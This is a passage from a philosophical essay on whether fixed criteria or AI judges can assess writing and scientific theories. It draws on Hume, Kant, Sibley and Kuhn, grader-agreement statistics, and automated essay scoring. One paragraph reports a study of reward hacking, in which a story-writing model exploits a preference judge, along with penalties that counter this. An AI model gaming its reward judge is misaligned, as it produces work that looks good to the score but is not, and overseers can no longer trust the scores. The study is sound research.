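Hume therefore takes the standard to be the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. He illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel,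 but the bystanders would have been harder to convince.

Hume thinks beauty belongs to the reader's feelings, although certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to producing them. Critics are therefore not simply instruments that detect something in a book, as his story of the key might suggest. Good critics set the standard because nothing interferes with their response, much as an object's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight.

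*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume has a second standard, the general rules of art. These rules only summarise what has pleased people in many countries and ages. Critics called the interruptions in Ariosto's stories a fault, and Hume agrees that readers enjoy Ariosto in spite of them. But he says that if readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions themselves, the interruptions could not be a fault, and the critics would have to give up their rule against them. A contract made of such rules would always be open to correction if readers' later verdicts contradicted it.

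Language models have plenty of practice and comparison. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, quotes the writer Celine Nguyen, who estimates that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. Nguyen still hasn't enjoyed a story by Claude Opus 4.8 more than Lydia Davis's stories, though Davis has almost certainly read fewer books. This is one reader's opinion, and it is more about writing than judging, but Hume would not have expected reading alone to make a critic.

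Hume also accepts that two readers can disagree without either being wrong. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. No contract could rank the three for everybody, but one that took the reader's age as an input might rank them fairly well for each reader.

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant denies that any rule can prove a poem beautiful. If someone reads him a poem he dislikes and cites famous critics to show that it obeys all their rules, he would sooner believe that the rules are wrong. Similarly, if someone tells him that a dish contains only ingredients he likes, he still has to taste it before he can judge it. Yet he also holds that people who call a poem beautiful claim that everyone should agree, unlike people who merely enjoy a smell.

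Other people's opinions can't settle the matter either. If a hundred people praise a poem that a reader dislikes, he may doubt himself, but their praise can't show him that he is wrong. Kant imagines a young poet who keeps believing his poem is good, whatever the public and his friends think. The poet changes his mind only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgement.

If Kant is right, a machine's verdict could never oblige a reader to find a poem beautiful. Neither could the verdicts of Hume's critics, and magazine editors turn down poems every day without expecting the poets to agree. Kant's argument is about whether a contract can replace a reader's own judgement, so it doesn't rule out predicting that judgement. He allows generalisations such as "All tulips are beautiful", which people can form by comparing many judgements, but he does not count them as judgements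 of taste.

### Sibley's argument about lists of features

Sibley (1959) argues in *Aesthetic Concepts* that no list of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies. Non-aesthetic features are those that anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can notice, such as that a poem rhymes or that a vase is pale pink. It takes taste to notice that the poem is "moving" or the vase "delicate", which are aesthetic terms.

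Sibley compares aesthetic terms with other words. "Square" has necessary and sufficient conditions. "Intelligent" doesn't, but being good at chess can only count in favour of someone's intelligence, and nobody could deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. A legal contract is valid if there was an offer and an acceptance, unless something like fraud defeats it. "Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. Someone can know that a vase is pale, slim and gently curved, with no features that count against delicacy, and still wonder whether it is delicate or insipid, because insipid vases have the same features. Similarly, regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley makes an exception only for negative conditions, where a feature rules out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting of a few very pale bars can't be garish.

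The obvious objection is that the features may interact in a lawful way that is too complicated to list. Sibley himself holds that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic ones. Suppose a poem's power $p$ depends on its metre $m$, which is 1 if regular and −1 if irregular, and its subject $s$, which is 1 for a march and −1 for a conversation:

$$p = m \times s$$

Regular metre makes a marching poem more powerful and a conversational poem weaker, so across all poems, metre alone doesn't indicate power. A program could still apply the rule for each kind of poem without error. Thirty such features, each present or absent, would have $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion. No critic could list them all, but a model might learn the pattern from examples if the pattern were regular enough.

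Sibley anticipates this and denies that the difficulty is "simply a question of extreme complexity". He argues that even if we had a name for every shade and curve, the same colour that makes one picture delicate could spoil another. But the same is true of metre in the formula above. His examples show only that features don't count separately, so combinations of features could still follow a law.

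Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, defends a restricted version of Sibley's view against the philosopher Eddy Zemach. Zemach argued that a colour-blind physicist can pick out red objects by measuring wavelengths, and that a snob with no taste could pick out delicate objects by learning their physical marks. Kulka replies that this assumes such marks exist. Red objects reflect similar wavelengths, but a well-balanced Bellini and a well-balanced Braque share nothing except their balance. He adds that repainting the Mona Lisa's mouth would ruin her expression while leaving over 99% of the canvas unchanged, so a nearly complete description of a painting doesn't make a verdict on it nearly certain.

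This is a good reply to someone who hopes to judge a film from a summary, but a machine that judges a story has the whole text. Sensitivity to small changes doesn't make checking impossible either. Changing one symbol can invalidate a proof, and a proof assistant's kernel will reject it. Language models have learned grammar from examples, but only experiments can show whether literary qualities are regular enough to learn the same way.

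Kulka concedes that rules work for descriptive terms such as "Gothic" and for negative ones such as "boring". If so, a machine could use a written contract to reject some bad stories but never to certify a good one.

Sibley also describes a man without taste who works out rules by careful observation and often says the right thing about a picture. Sibley thinks this man guesses that the picture is delicate rather than seeing it. Someone could easily tell him that a clumsy picture was delicate, and give a false explanation, without his noticing the trick. So Sibley accepts that a person without taste can predict some judgments correctly, but he expects the predictions to fail when somebody sets out to fool that person.

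### Measuring agreement

Hume's standard is useful only if qualified critics largely agree. If their verdicts had nothing in common, there would be no shared standard to compress into a contract. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 essays as pass or fail:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 68 | 12 |
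| First grader fails | 12 | 8 |

They agree on 76 essays. But each of them passes 80% of essays, so if they had marked at random at that rate they would still have agreed on about $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had passed half the essays and they had still agreed on 76, kappa would have been 0.52. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a language model judged whether predicted requests to edit a text matched users' actual requests, and a person checked 100 of its decisions, half of them matches. The person agreed with 93. Chance agreement was 50%, so kappa was 0.43/0.5, or 0.86.

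Essay graders left to themselves do much worse. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a paper collects more different grades as more people read it. The median correlation between two readers, which does not depend on the number of readers in this way, was only .31.

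That correlation limits how well a contract can match readers. Assume each grade is the sum of a merit that all readers perceive and an error peculiar to the reader. If two readers correlate at $r$, a perfect measure of the shared merit would correlate with the average grade of $n$ readers at

$$\sqrt{\frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}}.$$

With $r = 0.31$ between readers, a machine's scores could correlate at up to 0.56 with one reader's scores, 0.90 with the average of ten readers and 0.98 with the average of all 53. A machine could therefore agree with a reader better than a second reader does, and agree almost perfectly with a large panel even though its members often disagree with one another.

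The readers' differences weren't all random, so the assumption isn't quite right. Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about merit, but also five "schools of thought", which gave most weight to ideas, organisation, mechanics, wording or personal flavour. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar pattern with 20 readers and 38 essays, although their three schools were so weak that they could have been due to chance. A panel's average mixes the schools' judgements, so it may not match any member's view of good writing.

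If a contract is only for one reader, her consistent peculiarities are not noise. *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* argues that there is no hidden rubric for fiction that everybody shares, since the things readers want often conflict. It proposes that models rate stories on narrow dimensions, so that readers can look for the qualities they care about. This would give each reader her own contract. A magazine that prints one set of stories for everyone would still have to choose among those contracts.

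### Did training uncover a standard or create one?

Testing organisations could not give students grades that depended so heavily on who read the essay, so they began training graders with a rubric and sample essays. Senior graders choose several essays to illustrate each score. New graders mark other essays, compare their marks with the official ones and discuss the differences. During real marking, supervisors slip in essays that already have an official score, and they retrain or dismiss graders whose marks differ too much from it. Scores from trained graders commonly correlate at .7 or .8.

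Some of the reported improvement comes from how organisations count agreement, since they often treat scores one point apart as agreeing. On a six-point scale, two graders who picked scores at random would agree by this count 16 times out of 36, or 44% of the time. If both gave only 3s and 4s, they would always agree.

Training may have produced the rest of the improvement by removing carelessness and revealing a standard the graders already shared. Thompson gives this view some support in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, where he reports that English teachers consistently agree when they quickly sort papers by general impression, although nobody knows which qualities decide the sorting. Diederich's untrained readers also had a core of agreement, which suggests that the standard partly existed before training.

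To agree with other graders, a grader who cares most about ideas must learn to give organisation whatever weight the rubric gives it. If a different committee had written the rubric, he would have had to learn the opposite. Graders may also agree for superficial reasons. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes the criticism that graders who give one overall score read hastily and settle on their first impression.

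Comparing trained graders with good readers who have never seen the rubric could separate the two explanations. Suppose trained graders correlate with one another at .75 and untrained readers at .31. If training only removed error, the correlation between a trained and an untrained reader should be about $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.31}$, or .48. If that correlation stayed near .31, the extra agreement among trained graders would be about something that untrained readers don't value.

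Training probably builds on a core that the schools share and then settles their disputes by decree, as Hart's officials could settle the meaning of "vehicle". A machine that matches trained graders has therefore matched a standard that a committee had already partly set.

### From punched cards to nonsense essays

In 1966 the educational psychologist Ellis Page reported that a computer could grade essays about as well as a teacher. Assistants typed school essays onto punched cards, and his program measured features such as the number of words, the average word length, and the number of commas and uncommon words. Page called the qualities that make an essay good, such as fluency, "trins", and the measurable features that correlated with them "proxes". He then used a statistical procedure to find the weights with which the proxes best predicted human grades. The program's scores correlated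 with each teacher's about as well as the teachers' scores did with one another.

Later programs counted more sophisticated things. The Educational Testing Service, which had published Diederich's study, began using a program called e-rater in 1999 alongside human graders on a business-school admission test. It looks for grammatical errors, estimates how many parts an argument has and how long they are, and compares the essay's vocabulary with that of essays that got each score. In 2012 a public competition on school essays measured programs by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

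$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays to which the human gave a score of $i$ and the machine a score of $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The best programs scored about 0.8, close to the agreement between human graders. Neural networks then learned their own features from graded essays, and current language models can apply a rubric they were not trained on.

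Les Perelman, who had directed a writing programme at MIT, showed that such agreement could mean little. In 2012 he wrote an essay that blamed the cost of college on teaching assistants and their private jets, and e-rater gave it 6 out of 6. Two years later he and some students built a generator that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. A commercial scoring program gave one of its essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6.

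These programs had predicted grades fairly well. Suppose that in a sample of ordinary essays, human graders give half a point more for every extra 100 words, because students who have more to say write more. A program that learns this pattern will predict grades well. But if a student then adds 200 words of padding, the program will give the essay an extra point, whereas a human grader would probably take marks off. The program could not have learned to tell padding from substance if hardly anyone in the sample had padded. This is Goodhart's law again, since a writer who aims at the score has a reason to add length without adding quality.

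The Educational Testing Service later built a filter for essays from Perelman's generator, and a current language model would recognise them as nonsense. Better judges make cheating harder, because a feature like "the examples support the claim" is difficult to fake without improving the essay. But programs that write essays have improved too, and a model in training can try millions of essays, while Perelman tried a few.

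The judge in such training is often a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score $r$ and learns from pairs of texts that people have compared. It assumes that the probability of a reader preferring text A to text B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A one-point lead means about 73% of readers would prefer A. The comparisons only constrain scores for texts like the ones people compared, so a text unlike any of them can get a very high score that no reader's preference supports.

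*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies this problem in fiction. The experimenters train a model to write stories that score well with a Bradley–Terry judge from *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark built from votes on a Reddit forum for short stories. They also score the stories on a separate creative-writing benchmark, and when that score falls while the judge's score keeps rising, they conclude that the model is exploiting the judge. To counter this, they have a large model look for new tricks during training and a smaller one penalise every story that uses them. The contract is therefore no longer fixed, at least during training. The separate benchmark is also an imperfect check, because it too relies on a language model's opinion of the stories.

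### Language models as literary judges

Language models without special training were poor judges of prose in early 2025. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 judgements, mostly from experts, of which of two passages was better written. The models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, did little better than guessing. They did worst when one passage was by a person and the other by a machine, because they tended to choose the machine's. One model chose its own paragraph about a restaurant, which it praised for "emotional depth", over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

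Training on expert judgement helped a lot. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models to prefer professional writers' edits of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs over the originals. The best model scored 74% on the same test. Nine experienced writers then compared new passages, and their choices matched the trained model's 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. These figures may understate how good the model was, since the writers would not have agreed perfectly with one another.

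How well models judge writing depends heavily on the kind of model and the genre. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used pairs of texts that differed in appeal but not in objective quality. Ordinary reward models, which only output a score, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time, while models that reasoned in words before choosing did so 81.8% of the time. But individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% in one category to 92% in another, and a model that is right 18.2% of the time usually prefers the text that readers liked less. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, found that models matched human ratings of fluency or originality better than ratings of attractiveness, and that most models' ratings of emotion had no significant correlation with people's. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, also calls the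 evidence mixed. The models in most of these studies are well behind the best current ones, so the low scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

High agreement between machine judges is weak evidence that they judge well. *SAGE* (2026) reports agreement above 94% when language models interpret literature in several rounds of checking, but it leaves open whether models from different families would agree. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that judges from two families agreed with each other on reviews of scientific literature more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so they could reliably see something that the models missed. The paper suggests that both models were rewarding surface polish. Like trained graders, the models may share a standard that outsiders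 don't.

It also matters which people a machine should match, as Hume would have expected. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries from experts, paid crowd workers and two language models, using a statistic on which 0 again means chance agreement. On coherence, the crowd's median rating agreed with the experts' at only 0.02, so a contract trained on crowd ratings could match them well and still apply the wrong standard. The models agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on three of four criteria. On the fourth, fluency, the models' agreement with the experts was negative, yet a simple program that read their internal activations reached between 0.42 and 0.60, which shows that the activations contained information about fluency that the scores didn't reflect.

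A model's explanations of its verdicts need testing too. *What is Good?* (2026) extracts the criteria a model mentions in its reasoning, then spoils one feature at a time in five famous passages to see whether the score falls. This is a sensible way to test whether the stated reasons affect the score. But if Sibley is right, simplifying the vocabulary will ruin one passage and improve another, and five passages are too few to show whether that happens.

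Machines have made more progress at writing literary prose than these scores might suggest. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared language models with writers from top creative-writing programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a well-known author. Readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human excerpts when the models had only instructions and examples. After a model was trained on an author's complete works, these readers chose its excerpts over the human ones with a probability of 0.58 for quality and 0.74 for faithfulness to the author's style. General readers favoured the trained model's excerpts more strongly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which gave 28 writers unlimited time, also reports that models trained this way produced expert-level prose.

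These models learned by imitating books, with no judge or rubric scoring their attempts. That fits the idea that people can teach a literary standard by example even when they can't state it. But the standard in the contest was an existing author's style, and the 450-word pieces were too short to need a plot. Spangher and colleagues found some of the largest gaps between rubrics and trained judges in creative writing, so developers who want original fiction may not be able to rely on stated criteria, and it isn't clear that imitation would produce it either.

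Some evidence suggests that a model may be better at judging writing than at producing it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared small models at successive stages of training, using 1,400 very short stories. The later stages made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly increased the models' preference for predictable stories. A model that writes blandly may therefore still be able to pick out its least bland draft.

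### Bunyan and Addison

Hume thought some literary verdicts were beyond dispute. Anyone who put John Bunyan on a level with the essayist Joseph Addison, he wrote, might as well claim that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Bunyan was a tinker and Baptist preacher whose religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678) had sold enormously among ordinary people. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay ranked him with Milton as one of the two great imaginations of late seventeenth-century England. *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and far fewer people read Addison. (Hume's other example has held up better. He dismissed anyone who compared the poet John Ogilby with Milton, and nobody has revived Ogilby.)

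A judge trained on the verdicts of polite critics in 1757 and never updated would still rank Bunyan far below Addison. Premise 2 of the renegotiation argument also requires that new work led critics to change their criteria, and that they were right to do so. One version of Bunyan's story meets this requirement. In it, novels by Defoe, Richardson and Fielding led readers to value long narratives about ordinary people in plain prose, and Bunyan was a pioneer by that new standard.

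But Hume's critics may have been snobs. If so, they misapplied their own criteria, which forbade prejudice, and the later critics only corrected the mistake. Hume's contemporary Samuel Johnson praised Bunyan's invention and argued that the lasting approval of ordinary readers was the best evidence of his merit. Hume also judged great writers by lasting approval. A judge trained on book sales in 1757 might have judged Bunyan correctly without any change of standard.

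Or taste may have changed without anybody being right. The Romantics admired untaught genius, and a later generation may prefer Addison's polish again. Two centuries of admiration for Bunyan are some evidence against this, but schools and churches also helped to keep him in print. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought endless dispute was normal for concepts such as art, so critics may never settle which account is true.

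Kant's young poet suggests how a change of taste could be more than fashion. He comes to see his early poem as bad because practice has taught him to notice things he had missed. Hume similarly thinks a good critic can win over a bad one by showing him that a principle he already accepts applies to the work in front of him. If someone could have persuaded Hume about Bunyan this way, we would have good reason to call the change right. We would also have less reason to think, as premise 3 requires, that the old criteria left the matter open.

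## Good science: theory choice, fixed rules and peer judgement

Astronomers settled the dispute between Ptolemy and Copernicus, but critics may never agree on how good Bunyan is. Science is therefore a better place to ask whether a community can rightly change its verdict while keeping the same criteria. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought scientists' criteria largely stay the same through such changes but don't work as rules.

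In his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five qualities of a good theory. A good theory agrees with observation (accuracy). It contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories (consistency). It explains more than its author designed it to explain (scope). It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated (simplicity), and it leads to new discoveries (fruitfulness).

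Kuhn gives two reasons why this list can't determine which theory to choose. Words like "simple" are imprecise, so scientists can disagree about how well a theory meets a single criterion. The criteria can also conflict, and even accuracy alone can favor different theories for different observations. In the eighteenth century, the oxygen theory of combustion explained why metals gain weight when they burn, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which observations mattered more. Kuhn concludes that the criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

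A journal could try to turn the values into a rule by fixing a weight for each one:

$$S(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, v_i(T)$$

Here $v_i(T)$ is theory $T$'s mark for value $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. A committee could fix the weights permanently, but somebody would still have to give the marks.

Kuhn also thought disagreement is useful. If all scientists used the same formula, nobody would develop a new theory while its score was still low, so it might never get the work it needed. This is a good reason not to let one formula direct everybody's research, but a weaker objection to contracts in general, since a funder could split its money among several theories in proportion to their scores.

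### Copernicus in 1543

Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543. The formula would have had roughly these facts to work with:

| Value | Copernicus compared with Ptolemy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | About equal; both could misplace Mars by several degrees |
| Consistency | Worse, because a moving Earth contradicted accepted physics |
| Scope | About equal |
| Simplicity | Better at explaining the planets' motions, about equal for calculating them |
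| Fruitfulness | Nobody could tell yet |

Whether Ptolemy's or Copernicus's theory is simpler depends on what people want to be simple. Mars sometimes appears to stop and travel backwards for a few weeks. Ptolemy gave the planet an extra circle to explain this, while Copernicus explained it as the Earth overtaking Mars. But Copernicus also needed many small extra circles to predict exact positions, because he assumed that planets move in combinations of circles.

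Suppose Copernicus leads by two points on simplicity and trails by three on consistency. He wins only if the weight on simplicity is more than one and a half times the weight on consistency. If the committee measures simplicity by how much work the calculations take, his lead disappears and he cannot win with any positive weights.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman uses this case in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) to warn that filtering papers by such criteria can divert attention from powerful but immature ideas. Citing Kuhn, she says that Copernicus's system was also less accurate than Ptolemy's. Kuhn made the milder claim that, until Kepler revised it decades later, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

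A formula that ranked Ptolemy's system first in 1543 was not necessarily wrong, though. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus show a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce. In 1627 Kepler published tables, based on elliptical orbits, that were far more accurate than any earlier ones. Given this evidence, the same formula would have ranked a system with a moving Earth first. Premise 2 of the renegotiation argument requires the criteria to change, but most of the change here was in the evidence.

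The formula would have done harm if astronomers had used it to decide what to work on. The theory with the best support today may not be the one that most deserves ten years of someone's life. Kepler had to choose a theory to work on before his work could change which theory had the best support.

Kuhn has better evidence for premise 2 in how the weight scientists gave to different criteria changed over time. Before the seventeenth century, he says, only astronomers cared much about numerical agreement. It then became important in mechanics, and later in chemistry. Once chemists had made the weights of substances central to their work, they largely stopped asking why metals resemble one another.

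### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In Berlin in September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

Mercury's orbit was wrong too. The point where it comes closest to the Sun advances about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. A country doctor reported seeing it cross the Sun, and two astronomers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm any sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity adds an advance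 on each orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ give the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. This comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

If astronomers had followed a rule to keep Newton's theory and look for an unseen planet whenever an orbit didn't match its predictions, they would have been right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. If they had followed a rule to drop the theory instead, they would have given it up just before it led to the discovery of Neptune, one of its greatest successes. That discovery gave Le Verrier good reason in 1859 to expect another unseen planet, Vulcan, near Mercury, so he didn't obviously misapply any criterion.

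A more careful rule would be to propose the planet, search for it, and give up if nobody finds it. This rule eventually gets both cases right, but it doesn't tell astronomers when to give up. A small planet close to the Sun is hard to see. Supporters could also replace the planet with something harder to find, and as late as 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed Mercury's motion to a cloud of dust.

Imre Lakatos tried to improve on such rules by judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, and protect it by changing other assumptions, such as how many planets there are. The programme is progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. The prediction of Neptune is a clear example of progress. The prediction of Vulcan was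 also new, so Lakatos's test could not distinguish the two cases until the searches for Vulcan had failed.

His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that the test has no force without a time limit, and that any time limit would be arbitrary, because a programme that looks dead may recover. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and few astronomers took the idea seriously for the next 1,800 years. Lakatos conceded that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if he admits the risk, but thought that journals could refuse its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. A journal's contract would need a rule for when to refuse such papers, and Lakatos doesn't say how long to wait.

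Even the term "new fact" needed revision. Astronomers had known about Mercury's motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, so on a strict reading it was not new. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed counting a fact as new if the theory's author had not used it to build the theory. Lakatos accepted this change, which also gave Copernicus some credit for his 1543 explanation of the planets' backward motion. But a checker with only the theory and the data could not apply this test, which depends on how the author arrived at the theory.

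### A fixed aim

Neptune was where Le Verrier predicted, whatever astronomers thought of his methods. This is the best reason to doubt that scientific verdicts are process-bound in the way a lottery result is. Science may have a fixed aim, such as truth or successful prediction, while scientists revise only their methods and the proxies they use to judge progress. Doctors began giving placebos to comparison groups after learning that patients often improve without an effective drug, but they kept the same idea of what it means for a drug to work. Kuhn's chemists may likewise have given numbers more weight because numbers had proved a good guide to the truth.

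People already have a frozen contract for some predictions. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (p_t - o_t)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast probability of rain on day $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$. She therefore can't improve it by misreporting her belief. A revolution in meteorology would change the forecasts without giving anyone a reason to change the score.

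This contract can score a forecast only after the weather has happened, and somebody has to choose what to forecast. A forecaster could get an excellent score by predicting every day that it won't snow in the Sahara. Aiming for truth has the same problem, since a complete list of the pebbles on a beach could be true and worthless. If the aim is *significant* truth, people still have to judge what is significant.

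Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, draws a similar line. Novelty and significance are partly social judgements because they depend on what a field already knows and cares about. Validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims, depends more directly on the paper itself. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph that links its claims to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind them, so that a human or machine reviewer could check one link at a time. Ma doesn't expect blueprints to produce formal certificates, since science outside mathematics has no formal proofs to check, but they would separate the questions that may have fixed answers from the ones that depend on the field's interests.

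Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, argue that science aims at understanding rather than prediction, and that understanding requires someone to grasp why things happen and what would have happened under different conditions. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't explain why they fold as they do. On this view, even a system whose predictions were always right would not be doing science. Thais and colleagues also argue that people's values and interests affect which causes matter for understanding. If so, part of science's aim can change as those values and interests change.

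Thais and colleagues also call peer review and replication "constitutive" of science because, they argue, these processes make science trustworthy. This reason fits the model of a trial better than a lottery.

Even someone who cares only about truth has to decide how much evidence is enough. If accepting a false claim costs $c_F$ and rejecting a true one costs $c_R$, it pays to accept a claim when its probability is above

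$$\frac{c_F}{c_F + c_R}.$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 50%. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, as it might be for a claim that a drug is safe, the threshold is 90%. A machine can calculate the threshold, but people have to decide how bad each error is, and they may change their minds.

### Bayes and description length

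Bayesian confirmation theory turns the weighing of evidence into a calculation. For two hypotheses and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The first factor on the right is how much better $H_1$ predicted the evidence, and the second is how much more probable $H_1$ was beforehand.

Relativity predicts an extra advance of 43 arcseconds for Mercury and has no constant that anyone could adjust to fit. Nobody knew Vulcan's mass, so suppose it could equally well have caused any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and that astronomers can measure the advance to within one arcsecond. A result between 42 and 44 then has a probability near 1 under relativity and 2% under Vulcan, so the evidence favours relativity by 50 to 1. A physicist who had thought relativity a tenth as probable as Vulcan now thinks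 it five times as probable. A physicist who had thought it a thousandth as probable still prefers Vulcan by 20 to 1. Their disagreement need not last, because another independent result of the same strength would lead both to favour relativity.

Theories that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. An astronomer in 1859 who divided all his probability among the known explanations would have given none to general relativity, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. He could have set some aside for "something else", but he couldn't have calculated how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

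Another approach, minimum description length, prefers the theory that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

Suppose theory A takes 500 bits to state and another 10 bits per observation to record its errors. Theory B takes 1,500 bits to state but only 8 bits per observation. Under the rule, A is better below 500 observations and B is better above 500. A fixed rule can therefore favor different theories as observations accumulate, which is what a defender of frozen contracts needs.

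Ray Solomonoff had already shown in the 1960s how to apply a similar idea to every hypothesis that a program can express. His rule gives each program of $k$ bits a weight of $2^{-k}$, so nobody has to list the theories beforehand. This solves the astronomer's problem in principle, but no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Solomonoff's rule is therefore a contract fixed in advance that a machine can't fully run.

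Description length also depends on the programming language used. Switching from one general programming language to another provably changes every length by at most some constant, however much data there is. If the switch adds 1,000 bits to theory B and nothing to theory A, the rule picks B after 1,000 observations instead of 500. The choice of language matters little once there are millions of observations, but scientists often argue about theories long before then. The rule also counts every bit of data equally, so people still have to choose which data a theory ought to describe.

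### One chance in twenty

Working scientists have mostly used simpler rules. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested treating a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than about one time in twenty. That probability is called the p-value, and the rule $p < 0.05$ is an almost perfect example of a formal checker. It helps prevent people from reading too much into a lucky sample. If half of all patients normally recover from an illness, eight recoveries among ten patients on a new drug look impressive, but chance would produce at least eight about 5.5% of the time, so the result is not significant under this rule.

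The rule works only if researchers run one test and report it. If they measure 20 outcomes that the drug doesn't affect, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. They can also drop participants whose data weaken the result, or keep adding new ones until the p-value falls below 0.05. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that combining four such practices raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. They used the same practices to get a significant result for an impossible claim, that listening to a Beatles song made students more than a year younger.

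Honest researchers also misread the rule, taking a p-value of 0.05 to mean that a finding has a 5% chance of being false. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 80% of real effects. At the 0.05 threshold, they get 80 correct positives and 45 false ones (5% of the 900 false hypotheses), so 36% of their significant findings are false.

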